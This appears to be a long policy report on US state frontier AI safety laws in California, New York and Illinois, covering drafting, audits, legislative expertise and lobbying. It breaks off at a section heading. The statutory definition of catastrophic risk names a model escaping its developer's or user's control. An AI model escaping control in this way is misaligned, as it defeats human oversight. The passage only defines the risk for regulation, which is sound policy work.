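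New York legislators removed an audit requirement from their bill before passing it, and apparently removed its whistleblower protections too. The section list of the version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, includes nothing on whistleblowers. California's committee staff credited RAISE with protecting employees and contractors when they compared the two states' bills in September, but they had consulted an earlier version.

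Governor Hochul signed the June text on 19 December 2025, after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes part of her approval memo. The agreement created a new state office to receive incident reports. California's trade associations had raised a concern about models that other people modify, and the agreement addressed it by letting a developer state the limits of what it knew when reporting an incident with such a model.

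Legislators introduced the second bill on 6 January 2026. It cleared its second chamber on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law firm Alston & Bird had said the original act would take effect on 19 March. If that date was right, New York's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models was formally in force for eight days.

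The second bill repealed and replaced the RAISE Act's provisions, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the new provisions as closely tracking SB 53. The bill dropped the ban on risky releases and moved the start date to 1 January 2027. It also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

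Hochul's version is still stricter than California's in several respects. It keeps the 72-hour deadline, and it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a developer handles each subject, while California's law requires only a description of how the developer approaches it. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement every two years. Privately held companies must name in it everyone who owns 5 percent or more of the company. Developers share the cost of running the scheme.

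The larger difference may be New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's power to make rules as broad. SB 53's negotiators had removed the California attorney general's power to make rules about the law's scope, so New York can tighten its requirements by regulation in a way that California cannot.

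Hochul's complaint about a lack of specificity is fair for a phrase like "unreasonable risk", since a developer could not have known in advance where the state would draw the line. But she could have asked for a sharper definition, whereas removing the ban abandoned its purpose.

### How the audit got into the Illinois law

Illinois legislators had several frontier bills before them in 2026. State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed one of them, SB 3312, the *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), in February. The Illinois General Assembly's synopsis of the bill closely resembles SB 53, including a public computing cluster called ILCompute, and doesn't mention an audit.

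Illinois Representative Daniel Didech, also a Democrat, introduced a far stricter bill, HB 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. It would have barred large developers from using or deploying a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. Developers would have had to report stolen weights even if nobody was hurt, and chatbot companies would have needed a child protection plan. The bill would also have required an annual audit to check whether the developer had followed its safety plan, whether the plan was clear enough to judge compliance, whether its redactions were reasonable, and whether the developer's public statements might be false or misleading.

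A third bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, offered developers an easier way to comply. They could accept the European Union's safety requirements or sign a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The act would have lapsed once federal rules overlapped with it.

The eventual law came from a different bill, SB 315, which had been dormant since April 2025. On 11 May 2026, Edly-Allen filed an amendment that replaced its entire text. Moore (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations*, traces this version to two long hearings in April and private talks that included OpenAI and Anthropic. Edly-Allen had been sponsoring a Senate version of Didech's bill, and she told Moore that she switched because of "recommendations and red lines" from the talks.

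The annual audit was already in that first negotiated draft, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026). Edly-Allen justified it by saying, "We need to have outside reporting rather than reporting from within." The audit most likely came from Didech's bill, since Edly-Allen had sponsored its Senate counterpart. If so, the negotiators gave up that bill's ban on risky models and its child-safety rules but kept the audit. Her remarks and the legislative history of SB 315 don't show who insisted on keeping it.

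Trade associations tried to get the audit requirement removed. A representative of TechNet, whose members include many large technology companies, argued that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. Writing for NetChoice, another trade association, Bos (2026) called the requirement "an impossible compliance obligation on an unrealistic timeline" in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Opposition Testimony*. By then the Senate had given developers an extra year, until January 2028.

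Didech, who led SB 315 in the House, replied that legislators had looked into whether anyone could do the audits and had found a growing number of small specialist firms, as well as large accounting firms, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. California's legislators had judged in 2025 that this industry would need until 2030 to be ready. The two leading developers supported SB 315, including its audit requirement, which weakened the claim that compliance was impossible.

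Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency, Anthropic and the safety group Secure AI all raised concerns about the draft, and Edly-Allen's later amendments addressed them. The amendments made some audit requirements stricter and others looser. The first draft required only that auditors follow "best practices". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, requires them to have experience with technical experts in frontier model safety. It also bars an auditor and a developer from holding a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from tying payment to the audit's result.

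The state's own access to the audit report, however, narrowed. Under the first draft, the attorney general and the emergency management agency could read the report with only the redactions federal law required. The final text also lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from the state's copy.

Each year from 2028, a large developer will hire an auditor and give it all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may make the auditor read them at the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

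The audit checks whether a developer has followed the law and its own framework. It does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is any good, so a developer with a vague or undemanding one could pass every year. Didech's bill would have dealt with this by requiring a plan that would prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk if carried out.

An amendment filed on 19 May excused the original developer of a frontier model from responsibility for versions modified by unaffiliated people. Two days later, just before the Senate voted, another amendment recorded by the Illinois General Assembly removed that passage. The act does not otherwise address the point, so the original developer's responsibility for modified versions is unclear.

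The House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 on 27 May, 16 days after Edly-Allen filed the negotiated text. The Senate had approved it by 52 to 5. Republicans in both chambers co-sponsored the bill, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, said on the day of the House vote that he looked forward to signing it. He signed it on 6 July without demanding changes and called Illinois a "national leader in setting guardrails", according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026).

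### The three laws side by side

The laws share their main definitions almost word for word. They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

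| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Safety framework (large developers) | Publish, follow, review yearly | Same, described "in detail" | Same as California, from 2028 |
| Report on each new model | Basic facts; large developers add risk summaries | Same | Same, with summaries in machine-readable form |
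| Risks from internal use (large developers) | Confidential summary, normally every three months | Same | Same |
| Critical safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Annual, from 2028 |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on critical safety risks | No provision | Protects the same staff, and other employees under the general whistleblower act |
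| Disclosure statement and fees | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who seeks the main fines | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
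| Suits by private citizens | No claim to the fines | No right to sue under the act | No right to sue under the act |
| Federal rules accepted instead | For incident reports | For incident reports, with copies to the state | For the whole act, if the federal rules also require audits |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit in 2028 |

The fines apply to large developers that fail to publish a required document, report an incident or follow their own framework. None of the laws makes a developer pay damages to people its model harms. New York and Illinois expressly leave other legal duties and remedies in place, so an injured person could still try to sue under other laws.

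The drafters planned for a law from Congress (see the row on federal rules). A developer could satisfy all or part of a state law by meeting an equivalent federal standard, if the state recognised it. Illinois originally allowed this only for incident reports. The final text extends it to the whole act, but only if the federal standard requires independent audits at least as strict as Illinois's. California and Illinois also barred their cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

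### Did bargaining hollow the laws out?

A critic could object that a developer can release a dangerous model and still comply with the enacted laws, however large the risk, as long as it follows its framework and describes the risk honestly. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have made the release itself illegal.

Each developer also writes its own framework. According to the staff analysis of SB 53, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". A developer can loosen its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If it breaks the framework, California's maximum fine for a single violation is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

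The laws also required little that the leading companies were not already doing. Anthropic told California legislators that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. But the same letter gives the best answer to this criticism, which is that companies can drop voluntary practices and competition gives them a reason to. A legal duty to publish a safety framework and follow it makes it harder to drop those practices quietly, and companies can now be fined for misleading the public about the framework. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that usually favours free markets, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

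Newsom vetoed California's strict bill in 2024, so the alternative to a weaker bill there was no law. Hochul reportedly threatened to veto New York's bill as well. It looks like neither governor would have accepted the release ban, so it is hard to blame negotiators for failing to save it.

The same defence is weaker for the September cuts to SB 53. Nobody has shown that Newsom would have vetoed a bill that protected contractors or required reports of stolen weights, and what happened with audits suggests that a stronger bill might have become law. California dropped an audit requirement that would have begun in 2030. Eight months later Illinois passed one that begins in 2028, with two major developers in support and no dissenting vote in the House. The politics had changed in those months, so this does not prove that California could have kept its audit.

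A more favourable reading is that the bargaining produced a single standard that developers can follow. This was partly deliberate, as Illinois lawmakers sought a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists, according to Capitol News Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized", and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes them as essentially a national framework. But *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from a third law firm, describes an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws.

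The texts of the laws support the first two firms' view, at least for frontier models. A developer can write one framework and one report per model for all three states. It can report every incident to four offices (two of them in Illinois) within 72 hours and hire one auditor. This adds some paperwork, but the duties do not contradict each other.

A common text can still be strict. A company that operates in all three states must meet the strictest version of each duty, so New York's deadline and Illinois's audit now apply to developers in California whose models are available in those states. Copying California's text made it easier for New York and Illinois to add to it, since developers were already complying with the rest.

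The three laws may not stay aligned. New York's financial regulator can write new rules. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definitions of who is covered. Illinois's emergency management agency will make recommendations from 2029. The states have no joint process for keeping these changes consistent.

There is also little evidence yet about how well these laws work. California's Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature its first summary of incident reports by 1 January 2027, and the equivalents in New York and Illinois are due one and two years later, respectively. Judging by the texts alone, critics are right that bargaining completely removed the states' power over releases. They go too far if they treat the remaining duties as empty, because before 2026 no American statute required a developer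 to have a safety framework, let alone follow one.

Connecticut shares the least of this common text. Its 2026 law adopted only the whistleblower protection, which is the one major element of SB 53 that New York's law lacks. The protection is of limited use on its own. An employee in California can compare a company's conduct with its published framework and report any difference, but Connecticut does not require developers to publish a framework.

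## Where state lawmakers get technical expertise

Legislators who write a frontier AI law have to answer technical questions, such as which models to cover and what an auditor needs to see, but few have the training to do so. About 4 percent of state legislators trained as scientists, engineers or health professionals, according to an article in Issues in Science and Technology by three officials of the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, which funds science advisers in several legislatures. Shields and Eje (2026), in *Report Release*, describe a Rutgers University project that updated a database of these legislators and found very few with a background in AI. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act in the Assembly, is an exception, with a master's degree in computer science.

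More than a fifth of state legislators are typically new after each even-year election, which makes it hard for legislatures to build up experience. Most legislators therefore depend on their staff and on whoever outside the legislature offers help.

### Staff in a large legislature and a small one

Personal staff work for a single legislator, while committee staff analyse the bills before one committee. Nonpartisan staff, including the lawyers who draft bills, serve members of every party. Not every state has all three. Williams's *Overview of Legislative Staff and Staffing Structures* lists personal staff for members in Texas and Colorado but not in Idaho or Kansas.

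The 2021 NCSL census counted just over 33,000 staff in state and territorial legislatures, or between four and five per legislator. Congress had about 15,000, or 28 per member. The legislatures of New York, California and Pennsylvania each employed between 2,000 and 3,000 people, while those of Wyoming and South Dakota each employed fewer than 100. *State legislator pay, by state* (Chang, 2014) gives older NCSL averages of 8.9 staff per member in full-time legislatures and 1.2 in part-time ones.

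| | California | Wyoming |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 120 | 93 |
| Staff during the session, 2021 | 2,000 to 3,000 | Under 100 |
| Personal staff | Yes | None |
| Bill drafting | An office with more than 80 lawyers | A small office that also does research |
| Regular session | About 8.5 months on average | Opening day plus 39 working days in odd years, and a budget session in even years |

Wyoming's legislators work part-time and normally have other jobs, as the Wyoming Legislature's *About the Legislature* explains. The Levin Center's *State Oversight Report Wyoming* (2021) reported that they earned $150 a day during the session. A shared Legislative Service Office gives them staff support and training, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Behind the scenes* (2025).

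That office has struggled to keep up. When it had 39 staff, it handled an average of 132 numbered bills between sessions, up from about 100, according to the Associated Press' *Wyoming's Thin Legislative Staff Causing Concerns*. Its director, Matt Obrecht, told the Casper Star-Tribune that the office's lawyers often worked outside their fields and that it had begun outsourcing research. A lawyer there could draft a frontier AI bill but would have little time to check whether a company's technical objections were sound.

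In California, lawyers in the nonpartisan Office of the Legislative Counsel draft every bill and amendment, according to Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files*. They make sure the wording works as law, while committee staff examine whether the policy makes sense.

The July 2025 analysis of SB 53 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection is a good example of the second job. The committee's staff compared the bill with SB 1047 and set out the arguments for and against acting on limited evidence. They drew on the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They also proposed amendments that made the bill stricter. Legislators who read the analysis got an account of the subject that did not come from a company or an advocacy group, though the staff had heard from both.

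A large staff probably makes it easier to pass a frontier law, since California, New York and Illinois have both. But Pennsylvania has about as many staff as California and no such law. Legislators with few staff can still introduce frontier bills. Utah and Nebraska each had fewer than 300 legislative staff in 2021, and legislators in both states introduced a frontier bill in 2026. They could start from a text somebody else had written.

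### Science and technology fellows

Seven states have brought in scientists, doctors and engineers as temporary advisers: California, Connecticut, Idaho, Missouri, New Jersey, New York and West Virginia. These fellows usually serve for a year and are trained to explain science to policymakers. The Moore Foundation has supported such programmes over the past 15 years, alongside other funders.

Fellows' work depends on where they are placed. Some join a legislator's office or a committee, where they analyse bills and organise hearings at its direction. Others work in a research office open to a whole chamber. In Missouri and West Virginia, fellows write short briefs called science notes on subjects that legislators request.

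Missouri's programme, the MOST Policy Initiative, fulfilled more than 200 requests from 2020 to 2022, according to the Moore Foundation officials. Its notes touched on more than 150 bills in 2022 alone. It had helped 43 percent of General Assembly members. Republicans made up 62 percent of those members and hold about two thirds of all seats. The split suggests that legislators of both parties consider the notes neutral enough to use.

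New Jersey's fellows are closer to ordinary staff. Rutgers runs the programme through its Eagleton Institute of Politics, which has placed at least 11 fellows in legislative offices. A legislative aide said they advise on policy, draft legislation and staff committees. Half of the former fellows took full-time jobs in their host offices. The state legislature now helps fund the programme.

These figures come from the programmes' main funder and measure activity more than influence, since a brief can address a bill without changing it. The fellows work on topics ranging from energy to prisons, and the foundation's list of results includes no frontier AI bill. Illinois, which passed the strictest audit requirement, is not among the seven states.

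The programmes are also small. Most new ones aim for at least eight fellows a year, and the foundation officials say demand exceeds supply in every state. The foundation also funds an NCSL-run network that helps other states start their own programmes. NCSL gave planning grants of $100,000 to organisations in five states in 2023 and four more in 2024, but each programme still has to raise the money to operate.

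### State AI committees

Many states have asked a committee or task force to study AI before they legislate. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found such bodies in 31 states. Some states created a new committee by statute or executive order, and others gave the job to an existing one. The state decides what the committee studies, and the committee usually produces a report with recommendations.

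The researchers searched Google for each state's committee using up to 64 combinations of terms and checked the first ten results for each combination. They may have missed a few committees with unusual names or poor websites. Only 18 of the 31 states had published a report.

Migineishvili and colleagues coded the benefits and risks of AI discussed in all 18 reports, then compared the risks with a published catalogue drawn from academic research. The reports consistently gave more attention to benefits. Their discussions of risk tended to be short and unspecific, and overlapped only partly with the catalogue. The researchers study how people interact with computers, and they mainly criticize the reports for neglecting the social setting in which people use AI. But short, unspecific discussions of risk also do little to help someone decide which incidents a frontier developer must report.

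Migineishvili and colleagues cite a study by Parinandi and colleagues, which found that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws on AI. This does not show that the committees caused the laws. A legislature that cares about AI is more likely both to set up a committee and to pass a bill, so the association would probably appear even if the committees' reports had no influence.

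For frontier laws the association is weak at best. At least 28 of the 31 states with committees have not passed one.

### The California Report on Frontier AI Policy

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* is the expert study with the clearest effect on a frontier law. It came from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. The computer scientists Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court judge who heads the Carnegie Endowment. They published a draft for comment in March 2025 and the final version in June.

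The report used research on AI, case studies from other industries and modelling to develop general principles for regulating frontier models, but it did not endorse any particular bill. The following month, Senator Wiener turned its principles into legislation by announcing the amendments that made SB 53 a full bill on frontier models. According to Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's sponsoring organisations, the new provisions drew on the report's recommendations and wrote into law promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntarily.

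The bill follows the report most clearly in relying on transparency instead of fixed safety standards. The Assembly committee's staff then used the report to argue for further additions, including a requirement that developers disclose their capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they consider a model dangerous enough to need extra precautions. The staff also argued for an annual third-party audit as a way to carry out the report's advice on outside assessment.

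Legislators adopted only some of this advice. The final law requires frameworks to cover capability thresholds, but it does not require an audit, and it uses the kind of company-size threshold the report had warned against.

Most of what SB 53 took from the report resembled duties already in Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047. The report's larger contribution was probably political. Newsom had asked for rules with better evidence behind them, and Wiener could now present SB 53 as the advice of experts the governor had chosen. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, another sponsoring organisation, described the provisions as "recommended by Gov. Newsom's AI commission".

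The report may also have persuaded Wiener to drop the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. But the veto alone would explain that decision, since a bill with the same ban would have gone to the same governor.

### Working groups and model bills

Legislators also learn from each other. The best-known forum on AI is the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, led by James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut. It brought together legislators of both parties from more than 40 states to hear from experts and compare drafts. The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies and foundations, helped convene the group.

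The group's influence is easiest to see in bills about automated decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. Colorado's 2024 AI Act and Maroney's own bills in Connecticut use similar definitions and similarly divide duties between developers and the businesses that use their systems. The frontier laws instead derive from SB 1047.

A model bill is a complete text that a legislator can introduce with few changes. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an association of mostly conservative state legislators and private companies, offers one called the Right to Compute Act. Montana enacted a law of the same name in 2025. Under that law, the state may restrict the lawful use of computing resources only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

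That is close to the strictest test American courts apply to laws that limit constitutional rights. A ban on releasing risky models would be hard to defend under it. A duty to publish a safety framework would be easier to defend, because the developer could still train and release the model. An ordinary statute cannot bind later legislatures, so Montana could pass a frontier law that overrode the rule. Montana's law also requires a risk management policy where AI controls critical infrastructure.

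Montana is a natural place for a model bill to succeed because its legislature is among the four that NCSL lists as having the least time, pay and staff, along with those of Wyoming and the Dakotas. Safety groups also offer drafts, but the state's Republican majority was more receptive to this text, which limits regulation.

An enacted law can also serve as a model, as California's did in Massachusetts and Illinois. One advantage over borrowing from an association is that California's committee analyses and lists of amendments are public, so legislators elsewhere can look up which provisions companies opposed and what they said about them. But legislators who copy the law also copy its compromises, and may not know that the first drafts required more.

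### Groups that supply draft text

SB 53's three sponsoring organisations had different interests in the bill. Encode AI, also known as Encode Justice, began as a youth movement and campaigns on AI generally. Secure AI Project works on legislation about severe risks. Economic Security California Action focuses on economic policy. In its statement on the July amendments, Olle praised CalCompute, the public computing cluster, for giving people outside "a tiny handful of wealthy tech companies" access to computing power. Thomas Woodside of Secure AI Project spoke only about the transparency rules. A bill with both provisions could draw support from both groups.

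Outside drafts still pass through the legislature's own lawyers. In California, the Office of the Legislative Counsel must put a bill into the required form before a legislator can introduce it. A legislator may authorise people outside the government to talk directly to the lawyer drafting the bill, according to Capitol Weekly's *Legislative counsel*. A sponsoring organisation can then explain what a technical term is meant to cover and notice when a redraft changes the meaning.

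The public record names the organisations that sponsored SB 53 but not who wrote each clause. The sponsors did not write all of it. Much of the bill came from SB 1047, the committee's staff added some provisions, and the September amendments addressed opponents' objections.

The groups also supply experts. Encode AI's announcement of the July amendments included endorsements from Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI. It also quoted the head of the AI company Elicit and a founder of eight technology startups. A legislator with a few aides would find it hard to gather such a list. But a group that wants a bill to pass will not look for equally eminent opponents.

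Donors fund this work, and each group's leaders decide what it supports. Legislators keep formal control of their bills and can reject any suggestion, but that control is less useful if they cannot tell what a suggestion would do. Committee staff, who work for the legislature, are therefore an important check. On SB 53, they publicly pointed out what auditors and contractors would lose under the September amendments.

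### Does AI money place staff inside legislatures?

Critics have accused AI companies and wealthy donors of paying for people who work inside government. The best-documented cases are in Washington. Politico reported in 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were funding AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, has drawn even more criticism. It recruits specialists in AI and other technologies, places them full-time in government offices or think tanks, and can pay their salaries while they are there. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

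Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million, and Good Ventures gave it another $11.8 million in 2023. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife fund both organisations. Open Philanthropy has been a major funder of effective altruism, a movement in which many people believe that badly managed AI could be catastrophic.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, accused the AI industry of placing its own people in Congress to write the rules for AI, and called this "a conflict of interest". The Examiner instead suggests that effective altruists are using Horizon to promote their own policies, particularly limits on exports of advanced chips to China. The two accusations involve different interests, since export limits would work against Nvidia and other companies that want to sell more chips.

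The Examiner's main example is Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow and introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office did not answer when the paper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. The only remaining evidence that the fellow influenced the bill is the timing, but a senator who already worries about China and chips has good reason to want a technology specialist on his staff.

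Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions and does not screen applicants for ideology. It told the Examiner that fellows' work is "entirely driven by their host organization". A person close to the institute said fellows disagree about effective altruism and export controls, and some have published essays against heavy regulation of AI.

This answers the claim that donors dictate what fellows do, but it doesn't address the worry about selection. A programme chooses which subjects to recruit for and which applicants to accept, so donors who want Congress to pay more attention to AI can get that result without instructing anyone, even if the fellows disagree with one another. Whether that amounts to capture depends on what the offices would have done otherwise. An office that would have relied on a company briefing may well be more independent with an outside specialist.

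Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that privately funded fellowships were broadly positive, but asked why Congress relied on the technology sector "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself".

There is little evidence of anything similar in state legislatures. Horizon's call for its 2027 fellows offers salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000 and help with moving to Washington. It lists only federal offices and think tanks as past hosts, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written to recommend the institute to donors, also describes only federal and think-tank placements.

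Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that Horizon is expanding to state fellowships in Texas, but doesn't give the host offices, start date or number of fellows. The Texas legislature's next regular session begins in January 2027, so any fellows who started in 2026 have not yet worked through one. None of this connects Horizon to the frontier AI laws in California, New York or Illinois.

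The Moore Foundation's presence in statehouses is much better documented. Its money comes from technology, since Gordon Moore co-founded the chipmaker Intel, but it pays for advice on science in general, and its officials name no AI company among the funders in their account.

Capture could still become a more serious concern in the states than in Congress. A congressional office can weigh a fellow's advice against advice from many colleagues. In a legislature with one or two staff per member, a specialist paid by someone else might be the only person in the office who understands a bill. The New Jersey aide who praised the Rutgers fellows added, "I don't know what we'd do without the fellows!"

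States could reduce that dependence by hiring their own specialists, which Shields and Eje also recommend. One or two people in a nonpartisan research office could serve every member and would remain after a fellow's year ended. Few legislatures seem to be moving toward this. In the 2021 census, 29 states reported fewer staff than in 2015.

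## How advocates and companies lobby state capitols

Lobbyists can offer state legislators draft text, witnesses and polls while a bill is under consideration. States generally require lobbyists to register and disclose some of their spending, so public records show who hired them and roughly when, but rarely what they asked for. Two AI safety groups, Encode AI and Secure AI Project, promoted similar bills in three Republican states in early 2026, and their efforts are well documented. AI companies and their trade associations lobbied many of the same legislators.

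### Three similar bills in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee

Both groups hired the same Nebraska law firm within days of each other in early January, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026). By mid-March they had spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying there, not counting their own staff's time. On 15 January, Senators Tanya Storer and Carolyn Bosn, both Republicans, introduced LB 1083, which would have required large AI developers and chatbot companies to publish a safety framework called a "public safety and child protection plan".

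Secure AI Project had started earlier in Utah. Andrew Doris, one of its analysts, registered as a lobbyist there in October 2025, and the group also hired Greg Curtis, a Republican former speaker of the Utah House. The Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* reported that on 14 January Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Representative Doug Fiefia, a first-term Republican running for the state senate. Five days after the donation, Fiefia unveiled HB 286, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), which required the same kind of plan under the same name.

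In Tennessee, too, both groups registered lobbyists before Republicans introduced a bill. The bill had the same title as Democrat Daniel Didech's bill in Illinois, the Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act, so legislators in both parties were probably working from a common draft.

The Nebraska bill borrowed SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk but restored some provisions California had cut. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1083* (2026) would have required developers to report stolen model weights even if nobody was hurt, and would have allowed the attorney general to change by regulation which companies the law covered. Both groups had sponsored SB 53, so they may have seen Nebraska as a chance to recover what they had lost in California.

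The campaigns also used polls. Storer told a committee that 85 percent of 500 registered Nebraska voters polled would support requiring developers to adopt safety protocols for critical risks and child safety. In Tennessee, 88 percent of 503 likely voters polled supported almost the same proposition, according to the Upper Cumberland Business Journal's *Series of lawsuits has alleged that AI chatbots contributed to the deaths*. State Senator Ken Yager said such support was "not something I need to think twice about". Deseret News (2026) reported that the two groups commissioned a poll in Utah in which more than 90 percent of voters supported every part of HB 286. Encode then sent mass text messages that blamed opposition to the bill on "an unelected White House bureaucrat" and urged recipients to contact their representatives.

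These polls probably overstate support for frontier rules. A question that combines catastrophic risk with protecting children does not measure how many people would support rules on catastrophic risk alone. In another, more informative result from Nebraska, 61 percent worried more that the state would regulate AI too little, and 19 percent worried more that it would regulate too much.

Adding child safety had other advantages. President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws made an exception for child protection, which Storer pointed out to her colleagues. The White House still opposed Utah's bill. Child safety also attracted allies who would have had little reason to testify about bioweapons. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026) lists supporting witnesses from Mothers Against Media Addiction, the Nebraska Catholic Conference, the Nebraska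 Family Alliance and the state attorney general's office. In Utah, parents who had lost children to online harms wrote to the governor and legislative leaders in support of HB 286, according to News From The States' *White House blocks Utah AI bill*.

### The bill Google preferred

Nobody testified against LB 1083 at its hearing on 9 February. Google's lobbyist, Tim Hruza, was there to support a different bill on the same agenda, Senator Eliot Bostar's LB 1185, as were a state technology association and the Greater Omaha Chamber. LB 1185 required chatbots to disclose that they were not human, and it restricted sexual content and manipulative features for minors. It did not require developers to plan for catastrophic risks, and it protected the developer of an underlying model from automatic liability for what other companies did with it.

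In the Nebraska Legislature's transcript, *Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee February 9, 2026* (2026), Senator Brad von Gillern, who had just received a letter from the trade association TechNet, asked Bostar who TechNet was and whether "they" had brought him the bill. Bostar said the idea came from his own interest in the subject, and that he had then worked with the industry on the wording. He had also brought an amendment that reflected those discussions.

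The Computer & Communications Industry Association, another trade group, argued against LB 1083 in a letter five weeks later. CCIA (2026) complained that the bill forced two unrelated problems, frontier risk and child safety, into one plan, and praised LB 1185 as a "light-touch, practical framework".

A company that backs a narrower bill instead of fighting a broad one can support child safety in public while giving legislators a way to act that doesn't regulate its frontier models. In April the governor signed the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026), which contains a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act, the same name as Bostar's bill, and LB 1083 died three days later.

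### What the timing proves

The Examiner presents the sequence of lobbyists, cheque and bills as evidence that the two groups were behind the legislation. The dates show that both groups were ready when the bills appeared, but not whose idea the bills were, because a group would also hire a lobbyist shortly before a bill's introduction if a legislator had asked for its help.

Secure AI Project replies that lawmakers often approach it. A spokesman told the Examiner that public support for regulation probably explained "much of the inbound interest we have from elected officials". The claim is plausible, but the group benefits from making it, and the lobbying records cannot confirm it.

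Testimony and news coverage are better evidence than the dates of who helped write the bills. Doris told the Nebraska committee that he had worked with Storer and Bosn to develop LB 1083, and TechBuzz News (2026) reported that Secure AI Project had helped shape HB 286. Doris also said that governments were not always the best place to write highly technical requirements, and the committee's chair, Mike Jacobson, said he tended to agree.

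Fiefia was interested in the subject before he received the $10,000 gift, the fact that looks worst for him. He had worked at Google and had already passed an online privacy law. *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules* (Jenkins, 2025) reported that by September 2025 he was co-leading a national task force on state AI policy with a Vermont Democrat. Encode probably gave him the money because he already agreed with it. The gift could still have made him more willing to accept the group's wording, or to keep going when the White House objected. Fiefia did not answer the Examiner's request for comment.

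Bostar's account of LB 1185 should be treated the same way. Hruza thanked him for conversations they had after the bill was introduced, which shows that Google had access to Bostar but not that it gave him the idea for the bill.

### Who pays for the advocates

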